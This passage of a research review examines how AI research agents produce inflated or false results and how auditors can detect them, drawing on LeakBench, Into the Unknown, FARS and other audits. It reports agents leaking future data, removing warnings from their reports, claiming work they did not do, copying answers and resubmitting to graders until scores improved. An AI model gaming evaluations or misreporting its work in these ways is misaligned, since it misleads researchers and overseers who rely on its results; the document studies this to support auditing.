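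This problem persisted beyond the systems of 2025. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a coding agent that used the same validation data to select and evaluate a model, then removed a warning about this from its report. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that agents can run analyses in minutes that used to take weeks, so a researcher can try far more of them. Agents are sometimes cautious about picking favourable results, but the paper argues that this caution can't provide a statistical guarantee.

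### Predicting death from the length of a hospital stay

The puzzle experiments used no real data by design. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead had agents predict which patients would die in hospital, and examined which measurements the agents chose.

A hospital can't know how long a patient will stay until the stay is over, but old records list the length of stay beside the patient's age and diagnosis. The length of stay can be very informative about whether the patient died, since patients who die soon after admission, for example, have short stays. For a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die, it is what Kapoor and Narayanan call an illegitimate feature. Bao and colleagues call the problem prediction-time leakage. Procedures and complications that come after admission cause the same problem.

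They define it with a simple rule. Each task has a prediction time, and each measurement *j* gets an availability label:

A(j) = 1 if the hospital has the measurement by the prediction time, and 0 otherwise

A measurement calculated from several others gets the lowest of their labels. For example, a risk score that combines age (labeled 1) with length of stay (labeled 0) is labeled 0, meaning unavailable, regardless of the name the agent gives it.

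Bao and colleagues used three sets of records:

| Records | Admissions | Share who died | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hospitals | Generated by computer | about 8% | Admission |
| MIMIC-IV, from a single US centre | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission |
| 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission |

The same kind of measurement can be legitimate in one task and a leak in another, depending on the prediction time. In the MIMIC-IV task, a blood test from the first day is available at prediction time, but one from the end of the stay isn't.

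### An optimiser that leaked without a language model

In the most informative test, Bao and colleagues ran forward selection without a language model. This old procedure starts with no measurements, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the validation AUROC, and stops when further additions no longer help. On the simulated records, it chose all three leaking measurements in each of ten runs, usually adding the first of them within three steps.

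This procedure leaked because the validation records contained the same information from the future as the training records, so the leak improved the validation score. The procedure cannot deceive anyone or misunderstand an instruction, so neither explains the leak. Any method that keeps whatever raises the validation score will tend to keep such a leak. A language-model agent can search in the same way, but it also has medical knowledge that it could use to reject the measurement.

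When Bao and colleagues set the procedure to maximise AUPRC instead of AUROC, it again selected every leaking measurement in all ten runs.

To measure how much a leak had raised a model's score, the team trained the same kind of model again without the leaking measurements. On the simulated records, a model trained on all the measurements had an apparent AUPRC of 0.45, which fell to 0.27 without the leaks. Guessing would give about 0.08. The team had set the strength of the simulated leak to match one of its own earlier mortality studies, so the size of this drop isn't independent evidence. But the real records showed the same pattern. For example, a small language model that wrote its own code for the Chinese data had an AUPRC of 0.28 with the leaks and 0.14 without them.

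On the simulated records, the AUROCs of sound and leaking models all lay between 0.76 and 0.86, so none of these results was near-perfect.

### Why AUROC hardly moved

On the MIMIC-IV records, leakage raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. The increases differ so much because few patients die.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model that ranks patients by risk of death places all 200 just below 500 survivors. Each patient who died ranks above 9,300 of the 9,800 survivors, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a doctor working down the list would check 500 survivors before reaching the first patient who died, and the AUPRC is only about 0.16. A data leak that moved all 200 to the top would raise both scores to 1, an increase of 0.05 for the AUROC and 0.84 for the AUPRC.

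Someone comparing models by AUROC could therefore mistake a serious leak for an ordinary improvement. AUPRC makes the difference easier to see, but only if someone has also calculated it without the leak. On its own, an AUPRC of 0.45 could just as well come from a sound model with better measurements.

### What happened when the agents knew the rule

Bao and colleagues also tested agents built on commercial language models. Each agent could explore the simulated records in Python before choosing its measurements and model. In one version of the task, the instructions were to maximise AUROC, with no prediction time given. The other version added instructions to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking measurement.

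| Model and test date | No prediction time given | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Adding one instruction removed every leak with the two newer models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude avoided the leaks without it. In the runs without a stated prediction time, Claude checked that the leaking measurements raised the AUROC, then left them out because a hospital wouldn't have them at admission.

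The samples are small. Ten runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%, and three such runs are compatible with a rate of up to 71%. The Claude runs also used a different setting from the others, and an earlier Claude model had leaked in all four of its runs on another version of the task. The full logs of the August runs no longer exist, so those results deserve less weight than the September ones.

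The DeepSeek runs in September were a second attempt. In the first batch, which allowed fewer steps, nine of the 20 runs ended without a readable answer. Bao and colleagues then allowed more steps and made the new batch their main result, a choice they hadn't fixed in advance. But the readable answers in the first batch showed a difference in the same direction, with leaks in all three runs without the instruction and in none of the eight with it.

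### Disguising the leaking measurements

A simple defence against leakage is a list of forbidden column names, such as "length of stay". To test it, Bao and colleagues changed the column names but not the data. In one version, the columns had meaningless codes such as "f_01". In another, the leaking columns had names that sounded legitimate; for example, length of stay became "severity_index". They ran forward selection ten times with each set of names and compared the list with a program that checked each measurement's provenance.

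| Column names | Runs with a leak | Leaks caught by name | Leaks caught by provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Meaningless codes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Misleading names | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The list also failed when a leak was part of a new combined measurement. The provenance check caught such leaks whether or not the components were declared, because it treats any new measurement of unknown origin as unavailable. One of the early Claude runs had already included a leaking column in new count variables.

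Clear names may still help a language model avoid a leak. A small model that wrote its own code leaked in three of five runs with the original names and in all five readable runs with changed names, but these are too few runs to be sure.

The provenance check relies on truthful records, so it accepts a measurement that an agent falsely declares to come only from admission data. It also misses some mistakes in data preparation, such as rescaling values with averages from the whole dataset. The check made no errors on 90 test submissions, but the same team wrote both the check and the submissions, and independent experts haven't yet confirmed the availability labels.

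Deleting the measurements the program had flagged and retraining the model eliminated the leakage in all ten runs. Bao and colleagues also let language models correct their own choices after feedback. One small model failed in all three runs when warned only that its submission had failed, but succeeded in all three when given a statement of the prediction-time rule, even though the statement named no measurement. The team concluded that a fixed rule was enough for leaks this simple and that the language model's help was unnecessary.

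### Gaming or a badly specified goal

An agent told only to maximise AUROC, with no prediction time, does not break any instruction if it uses the length of stay, and whoever set the goal is at least partly at fault. A careful statistician would have asked when the prediction had to be made, and Claude's behaviour shows that an agent can infer the answer. But forward selection leaked just as reliably as the language models did, so the results without a stated prediction time are not evidence that the models intended to cheat.

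Leaking after an explicit instruction is closer to gaming, and in these tests only the August models did it. Even then, an agent might have failed to recognise which columns contained later information. When Bao and colleagues added a warning that a program would check for leakage, the number of leaking runs fell from nine to five with DeepSeek V3 and from four to none with GPT-4o. The models may have been able to recognise the leaks all along and avoided them only when they expected a check, or the warning may have given them a hint by naming the problem. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as DeepSeek's about one time in seven.

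In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the systems to choose four of 20 puzzle datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. That looks like a preference for tests likely to produce good results. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its selections, regardless of their difficulty.

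Agent Laboratory was also careless about which accuracy measure it reported. Luo and colleagues offered it two equally valid versions of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one would score lower than the other. When the instructions listed first the version that gives more weight to cases with many different shapes, the system reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it scored lower. With the order reversed, the system reported both versions in 17 runs and only the higher-scoring one in the other three.

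Other agents have taken shortcuts that are harder to excuse. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run in which the agent copied the answers from a file of project notes and never read the training data. In programming experiments reported in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of agents broke an explicit rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work.

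A score inflated by leaked data is equally misleading whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If the goal omitted the prediction time, adding it may be enough, as it was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. If an agent ignores instructions, someone has to withhold the forbidden data or check every measurement before accepting the result.

### How far the results carry over to newer models

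The instruction to predict at admission failed in nine of ten runs with one DeepSeek model in August and in none with its successor in September. Besides the model, Bao and colleagues changed other parts of the setup, including the number of steps, and they decline to say which change made the difference. GPT-4o was already old when they tested it, so its results are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026.

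Models available at the same time can differ just as much. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared papers written by nine AI agents with the code behind them, and the share of checks that found a mismatch ranged from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to 84% for the worst agent. But GPT-6 Astra leaked in every LeakBench run that gave no prediction time, so an agent that avoids one kind of error can still make another.

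Luo and colleagues' percentages describe two systems from 2025, one of which wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early that year. A newer language model might be less likely to invent data or hide having done so. The selection problem depends more on how developers build the system. If the selection step has access to the test scores, even a much better model could use them. Developers can prevent this by withholding the scores until the choice is final.

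## Errors found in papers that AI agents wrote

In open-ended research, unlike in the controlled tests, nobody knows in advance what a sound result looks like, so an auditor has to compare an agent's paper with the code and logs behind it. Several groups did this in 2026 and found errors in a large share of the papers, but most of these errors would not make a result look suspiciously good.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each follow-up, they had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and had to submit a new paper with their code and logs.

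### Three gates

Each of the 135 papers had to pass three gates. The integrity gate checks whether the paper matches the record, for example whether its numbers come from logged runs. The completeness gate checks whether the agent handed in the required files, and the sufficiency gate checks whether the follow-up met the scientist's conditions for success. The agents' instructions contained all these requirements.

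No paper passed all three gates. On integrity, 114 failed. Only one paper was complete, and none met every condition for success.

These results come from strict grading, in which one failed item fails the whole gate. The integrity gate has about 18 items per paper. If an agent passed each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 18 in 15% of its papers. At 65% per item, it would pass all 18 in about one of every 2,300 papers. Lee and colleagues therefore also published the share of items passed and a milder grading that requires passing only 90% of the items.

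| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing at least 90% of items | Papers passing all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Each of the other six | 54% to 67% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The milder grading helps the three best agents but not the rest, so strictness alone doesn't explain the 114 failures. Strictness matters more for completeness, where 128 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a plan time-stamped before the evaluation. A paper can fail on that while its science is sound, but 83 papers also missed the scientists' targets.

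The most common integrity problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that didn't match the logs (85) and claims of work that the agent hadn't done (68). Some began as carelessness. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the faulty schedule as its list. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, even though four planned runs had never been scheduled.

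### A language model as judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which scored highest. It graded each paper four times, and a paper was counted as passing an item only if it passed in at least three gradings. This guards against random errors but not consistent bias.

To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the original papers' authors to assess three agents' follow-ups without knowing which agent had written which. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a follow-up had met its goal. This is weak support for the grading because the judge had failed every paper on the scientists' conditions, so the comparison can't show whether it would recognise a success. None of the questions to the authors was specifically about integrity.

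*Beyond fabrication*, the companion study of the same papers, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then those by models with public weights, so favouritism by an OpenAI judge doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents did best. But the pass rate clearly depends on the judge, and nobody settled which judge was right where they disagreed.

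### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the logs may be invented, or it may be a real result that was misattributed. To find out which is more common, *Beyond fabrication* labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Excluding settings and extraction errors, 53 lacked support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving them, or taken them from earlier literature. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the paper estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

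One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 (1 is perfect) for its new quantum method, but that value came from the older method used for comparison. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

Invented and misattributed numbers mislead readers equally, but searching an agent's files for a reported number can catch only the invented ones, and not reliably. The files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere in them. When researchers altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An auditor therefore has to check which run produced a number, not just whether it appears in the files.

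Two members of the research team assigned the labels, and they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both assessed. The labels cover only one benchmark, so the 81% may not hold for agents in other fields.

### A gain that matched too well

The August 2026 study *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* examined 800 runs, in which eight combinations of language model and software each attempted 100 research tasks. Human experts and a language-model judge sorted the failures into 45 patterns. In one pattern, which the judge found in 44% of runs, an agent gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

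A clear example comes from a task on classifying waveforms. The agent, running on the model MiniMax M3, generated artificial signals with the formula

V(t) = A × (e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁))

This describes a pulse that rises quickly and fades slowly. *A* sets its height, τ₁ how fast it rises and τ₂ how fast it fades. The agent gave each class of signal its own range for these values, added noise, and trained a neural network to recognise the classes.

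The agent cleaned up the signals by replacing each one with the best-fitting curve of the same formula, which raised accuracy by 28.8 points, from 40% to 68.8%. The published paper behind the task had reported exactly the same gain from this step. The agent's final accuracy of about 90% also matched the paper's, and the agent took the agreement as validation.

But the class determined *A*, τ₁ and τ₂, so a fit that recovers those values nearly recovers the label. Suppose two classes differ only in height, 1.0 against 1.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single reading at the peak would identify the class 58% of the time. A fit that combines as much information as 100 such readings would reduce the error in the height to 0.05 and raise accuracy to 98%. A neural network can also learn to combine readings, but the fit has the correct shape from the start because it uses the formula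 that generated the data.

The study calls this a hidden data leak, but "circular reasoning" may be a better name. Fitting a curve is a legitimate way to remove noise if real signals follow that curve and real classes differ in its parameters. The agent had assumed both when it created the data, so its experiment couldn't test either assumption.

The exact match should have raised doubts. Even if the true gain in the simulation had been 28.8 points, a test on 1,000 signals would typically miss that figure by a point or more and match it to the decimal only 2% or 3% of the time. An agent that adjusted its simulation until the numbers agreed would match it nearly every time, so an exact match is about 40 times as likely with tuning as without it. The case description doesn't establish that the agent did this, and a few exact matches will occur by luck among 800 runs.

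In another run, the agent openly adjusted six parameters until its model reproduced four published decomposition temperatures to within about 0.1 degrees, then presented the agreement as evidence for a mechanism. Such a close fit is unsurprising when a model has more adjustable parameters than targets. An automated grader that compared the agent's conclusion with the published one still gave it 0.9 out of 1.

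When someone reruns the original code on the original data, the result should match the published number exactly, so a match is reassuring. On new or artificial data, a sound result should usually differ a little from the published number.

The 44% figure is less reliable than the individual cases. The judge had instructions to list 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, which makes it more likely to report faults. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, about 15% of the patterns the judge reported were not among those the experts found, and it missed about 19% of the patterns they did find.

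### An audit by human reviewers

The system that Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *FARS* ran for 417 hours, starting from nine topics in AI research, and produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. The team published all of them, including weak papers and negative results. Human volunteers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, with access to the code, logs and raw output.

The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. No rating was above 6, and 18% were exactly 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer.

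Reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers (28%). They were supposed to do so only for deception or contradictions with the files, not for ordinary weaknesses. Many more reviews described a problem without calling it a violation:

| Problem | Reviews that described it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or leakage | 64 | 22 |
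| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that didn't exist or didn't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Invented or unverifiable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused citations | 16 | 13 |

Violations were most common in the lowest-rated papers. Reviewers recorded a violation in 44% of the reviews that gave a rating of 0 and in 2% of those that gave a 6. Part of this pattern arises because a reviewer who finds made-up results will give a low rating. The papers' results also rarely looked too good to be true. In 21% of reviews, reviewers complained that the improvement was marginal.

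The 28% figure could be too low, because reviewers often disagreed. If each of the 39 papers had two reviews, the average number, about 31 of the 78 reviews recorded no violation. The reviewers also weren't fully independent, since two of those named co-wrote the FARS paper.

Rates from different audits can't be compared directly. FARS has a 28% violation rate and *Into the Unknown* an 84% failure rate, but a volunteer looking for serious breaches will flag fewer papers than a program that checks 18 items and fails a paper for a single error. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an evaluation of the original AI Scientist that found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven papers. It also cites a benchmark of deliberately constructed integrity dilemmas, in which 34% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work.

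### Which errors look too good

These audits combine three kinds of error that affect a paper's results differently.

| Error | Example | Does the result look too good? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated score | Forecasts with an error of exactly zero | Often, if the inflation is large |
| Untraceable number | The baseline's 0.9992 reported for the new method | Only if the wrong number happens to be very good |
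| Undisclosed change of method | 400 rounds of training in the paper, 320 in the logs | Usually not |

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that got zero error on a task where the best published error was 0.21. The agent had to learn how a simple model of the atmosphere behaves from noisy, incomplete observations. It estimated the model's main setting as 8.004, replaced the estimate with the standard value of 8, and ran the standard equations from the exact starting points of the test cases. A forecast learned from noisy data can't be perfect, so the score alone was enough to expose the problem.

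Other inflated scores are harder to notice. One agent sent 128 submissions to the grading program and kept the cutoff with the highest test accuracy, which is much like reporting only the best of many variants. Another gave the most informative measurements to its preferred method but withheld them from a neural network, then reported that its method's error was eight times lower than the network's. Only that margin looks too good, because the method's 6% error is unremarkable.

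*ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 papers written by AI agents and describes one with a false score and another with a false method. The first paper was internally consistent, but its score was wrong by six orders of magnitude. Rerunning the official scoring program exposed the error immediately because the submitted code crashed. The second paper reported a score of 3,311, close to the average of 3,214 from reruns, but it described a completely different algorithm from the one in its code.

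An undisclosed change can also inflate a score, as when The AI Scientist v2 replaced its noisy test data and reported a score of 100%. But a paper that claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine may still report an accurate average. Misattributed numbers can be too high or too low. Agents may tend to use the more favorable ones, but *Beyond fabrication* labels only where a number came from, not whether the mistake helped the method.

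The counts from Lee and colleagues suggest that a minority of the 135 papers had a problem that could directly raise a score or a margin. Of the 135, 23 used held-out data during development, 15 misreported a baseline and two presented fixed values as computed results. Depending on how much these groups overlap, they include 23 to 40 papers, compared with 90 whose text didn't match the code.

### How often do human researchers make these errors?

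None of these audits graded papers by human researchers under the same rules. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* repeatedly contrasts agents with human scientists. The most common failure it reports, found in 82.5% of runs, is that an agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and leaves the conclusion unchanged. It argues that a human researcher would have to fix a broken baseline before publishing. That is an assumption, and the Duke cancer-drug papers show that people don't always correct errors they know about.

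The closest figure for humans comes from psychology, where *Beyond fabrication* cites a study that used software to recalculate roughly 250,000 published p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. About half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the other statistics reported with it. This check uses only the published paper, so it can't detect a number that matches the others but comes from the wrong experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also read the code, found leakage in four of 12 papers on civil war, but they looked for only one type of error in one small field.

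The comparison with human papers could favour either side. Agents in these studies handed over all their files, while human authors usually publish only a selection, so auditors have more chances to find errors in the agents' work. But the published human papers have passed peer review, and the agents' papers were unfiltered.

Even at the same error rate as human researchers, agents would produce more flawed papers because they write so much faster. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours. At that pace, a 28% violation rate means two or three papers with a recorded violation every day.

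A fair test would give human scientists the same 15 follow-ups, keep all their files, and have graders assess both sets of papers without knowing who wrote them. *Into the Unknown* already has grading rules, so if any of the scientists who wrote them carry out their own follow-ups, the same judge could grade those papers too.

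## Which checks expose a false near-perfect result

A reader who doubts a near-perfect score can check the result itself and, if an agent produced it, the agent's records. No single check finds every flaw. Some expose mistakes in the analysis but miss mistakes in the laboratory, and others do the reverse, so a passed check is informative only if the reader knows which flaws it could have found.

### Shuffling the labels

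In a permutation test, an analyst shuffles the labels at random, repeats the analysis and records the score, many times over. Shuffled labels have no connection with biology, so the scores show what the analysis produces when there is nothing to find. If *b* of *m* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

A permutation test shuffles the labels *m* times and counts the *b* shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. Its p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If the labels mean nothing, the real arrangement is one of *m* + 1 random ones, and the p-value is the chance that it ranks so high. Adding the ones also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

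Suppose a team has data on 40 people and 6,000 genes unrelated to the outcome, picks the ten best genes using all 40 people, and then cross-validates a classifier. The classifier will score about 96%, by the formula in the section on planted errors. If the analyst shuffles the labels and repeats the whole process, including the choice of genes, the shuffled scores will also average about 96%. Around half of them will match or beat the real score, so *p* is about 0.5 and the real score is no evidence that the classifier works.

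But suppose the analyst keeps the ten genes and repeats only the cross-validation. The team chose those genes because they fit the real labels, so the genes don't fit the shuffled ones. The shuffled scores fall to about 50%, none of the 999 shuffles comes near 96%, and *p* is 0.001. This shortened test only confirms that the ten genes fit the real labels, which the selection had already guaranteed.

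A low p-value can be misleading even when the analyst repeats the whole analysis for each shuffle of the labels. If some genes do carry a signal, the leaking analysis might score 100% on the real labels and 96% on shuffled ones. The p-value could then be low even though leakage alone would have produced most of the score. The average shuffled score is therefore as important as the p-value, and for two groups of equal size it should be close to 50%.

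The analyst also has to repeat any search for the best method on the shuffled labels. For example, Boulesteix and Strobl's best variant had an error of about 12% on the real labels of a colon dataset, which should be compared with the best variant's 31% on shuffled labels. They shuffled the labels of real data instead of generating random data because shuffling preserves the correlations between genes. They also kept the mix of the two real groups the same in each shuffled group, so that no shuffle resembled the real labels by chance. This balancing is useful for measuring bias, but the p-value formula assumes ordinary shuffles, in which every arrangement is equally likely.

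### Why a batch effect can pass a full shuffle

Suppose a laboratory measures 30 patients and 30 controls on two plates. One plate holds 27 of the patients and three controls, and the other holds the rest. A model that detects only the plate is right 90% of the time. Shuffling all the labels breaks their link to the plates as well as to the disease, so the score falls to 50% and the model passes the test.

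The remedy is to shuffle labels only among people on the same plate. Each plate then keeps its share of "patient" labels, and the model still scores 90% on the shuffled labels, which shows that it relies on differences between plates. If one plate holds all the patients and the other all the controls, shuffling within plates changes nothing, so the test is useless.

Repeated samples from the same person cause a similar problem. If each person supplied three samples and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set, a model can score well by recognising people. Shuffling the labels sample by sample hides this, because it gives one person's samples conflicting labels and recognising the person no longer helps. If the labels are shuffled person by person instead, each person's three samples still share a label, so the score stays inflated and the problem shows.

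These are the approximate scores for studies with no real signal:

| Flaw | Real labels | Shuffling for the last step only | Shuffling all samples for the whole analysis | Shuffling within plates or by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes chosen on everybody | 96% | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Plate matches diagnosis for 90% of people | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Model recognises repeated samples | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

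A measurement that nobody would have when making the prediction, such as length of hospital stay, passes every version of the test because it really is associated with the outcome.

### Keeping the labels and removing the biology

A negative control keeps the real labels but replaces the data with something that can't contain the claimed signal. Gihawi and colleagues did this with microbes that sequencing had never detected. An analyst could also classify scans with the organ blacked out, or use only the part of a blood spectrum where no protein can appear. The ovarian data had separated patients from controls in that part of the spectrum.

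A negative control that uses only the empty part of the spectrum can reveal a batch effect that a full shuffle of the labels misses, because the labels keep their link to the laboratory. A high score doesn't identify the cause, since selecting measurements using data from all participants, including the test set, would also raise it. A score at chance is only partly reassuring, because a difference between plates might change the protein signals without affecting the empty part of the spectrum.

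Predicting the batch is a more direct check. The analyst runs the same analysis on healthy people only and tries to predict the plate instead of the diagnosis. If the model succeeds, handling has affected the data. How much this matters depends on how closely plate and diagnosis match, so the analyst should also try to predict the diagnosis from plate, date and hospital, without any biological measurements. In the example with two plates, that prediction would be 90% accurate. Neither check can find a difference that nobody recorded, such as how long the tubes stood before freezing.

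### Removing measurements and repeated patients

Another check is to look at the measurements that contribute most to the model's predictions, ask whether they make sense, and retrain the model without them. If a single illegitimate measurement produced the score, the score should fall sharply. LeakBench's provenance check can find such measurements even when their names look harmless, provided the record of when each became available is correct.

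Removing the top measurements doesn't expose a flaw that is spread across many of them. In the earlier example of a batch effect spread over 250 measurements, removing any ten would lower the accuracy only from 99.1% to 99.0%. A disease that changes hundreds of proteins would give the same pattern, so a stable score doesn't show whether the disease or a batch effect is responsible.

An analyst can find repeated patients by counting the distinct patient numbers and searching for pairs of samples that are unusually similar. The analyst then keeps all of each patient's samples on the same side of the training-test split. These checks would have exposed the duplicated test samples in the Duke study, but they can miss a patient who appears under two numbers with measurements taken years apart.

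Repeating the selection of measurements inside every round of cross-validation removes the leak that raised the ovarian metabolite score. It doesn't fix flaws already in the data, such as a batch effect or a forbidden measurement. It can correct for choices made after looking at all the results only if the analyst can write those choices down as a procedure and repeat them in each round.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

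External validation can expose the widest range of errors. A model that succeeded because of chance, leakage or the way one laboratory handled its samples should fail on patients from another hospital, provided nobody adjusts it first. It may still pass if both hospitals share the flaw, for example if both draw patients' blood on a ward and healthy people's at a donation centre.

A model's failure on data from a new hospital is harder to interpret than a success. The original score may have been false, but the new hospital may also have a different instrument or sicker patients. Testing many models on the new data and reporting only the best one would bring back selection bias.

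Tests that researchers call external vary in how strict they are. *DiscoveryAgent* reports an AUROC of 0.971 for a model that picks out nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements. An astronomer developed it with an AI agent over 16 rounds, in which the agent trained 190 model configurations. The team tested the model on a separately built sample and found that the models' ranking stayed the same after they removed galaxies shared with the earlier data. But the sample came from the same sky surveys, and the team retrained the model on part of it. The test therefore shows that the training recipe works on a new sample, but it doesn't show that the finished model would work with another telescope. The task also seems fairly easy, since an earlier classifier had an AUROC of 0.951 on the same test.

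### What an auditor needs to see

When an agent has done the analysis, an auditor also has to find out which steps it took and which results it left out. Luo and colleagues tested how much of this is visible in a finished paper. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, leakage, misusing accuracy measures, and selecting results by their test scores. Half of each set had the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code.

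| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects it flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects it wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Accuracy for leakage | 45.5% | 80% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when given only the paper. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

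The 80% for leakage may be too high. The two research systems had not leaked test data on their own, so the researchers planted the leaks by changing the code to add the test set to the training data and editing the logs to match. Such a blunt leak may be easier to find than one caused by choosing measurements on the wrong set of patients.

The even mix of flawed and sound projects also makes the auditor look more useful than it would be in practice. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the auditor would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be right.

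Newer models find far more errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. The best models found about 30% of errors in early 2025, five in six by February 2026, and 99% in July 2026. The 99% comes from tests with a single error each, and it measures only how many errors the checker found, not how often its flags were right. The researchers studied that with an earlier model.

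### Records that an auditor can follow

How an agent keeps its records also affects detection. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* saves every request, result and version of the code in a structured archive. To test whether this helps, the Stanford-led team took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the altered claims.

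The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims that the auditor finds with the share of its flags that are right. Finding 24 of the 25 altered claims with one false alarm would give 0.96. The auditor averaged 0.965 with the full archive and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have given 0.67, so without the archive the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

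The team repeated the test with two other agents, whose records were notebooks or an unstructured folder of files. Auditors did worse with these records, even though the evidence was usually there. In one case, the team changed the reported share of stars with measurements in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in another file that the summary pointed to. The team also removed a warning from a coding agent's report about using the same validation data to choose and evaluate a model, and all three auditors of that record missed the removal.

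In a smaller experiment, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found one error in total, while the four who could also question an audit agent found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were small, and the team that ran both experiments had also built the system. The planted errors were also detectable in principle because they contradicted the record, whereas an accurate report of an analysis with data leakage would not contradict it.

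### Tracing the training data

If a report accurately describes a step that leaks data, someone still has to ask where the data came from to find the leak. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a review tool, described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, that links an agent's decisions to the code and files behind them and makes the agent inspect that evidence before reporting a result. They tried it on five tasks based on problems other developers had posted online.

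In one task, an agent had to choose between versions of a classifier. The baseline got 86 of 120 validation cases right, or 71.7%. Another version, trained on the original 200 samples plus 80 more, got 90 right, or 75%. Without the review, the agent chose the second version and reported a gain of 3.33 percentage points. With the review, it traced the extra samples and found that eight were slightly altered copies of validation cases. It disclosed this and kept the baseline.

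The leak may not explain the whole gain. If the eight copies came from eight different cases, the baseline would already have got about six of them right, so memorising them would add only about two correct answers. The other two correct answers gained could easily be luck. Either way, a score of 75% would not have looked suspicious.

Sun and colleagues ran the task once with the review and once without it, so the comparison shows that the review can work but not how often it does. In another of their tasks, the agent's software passed all four checks of its connection to an outside service, but the checks reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Passing them was not evidence that the connection worked, because a broken connection would not have made them fail.

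### What happened when agents ran the code

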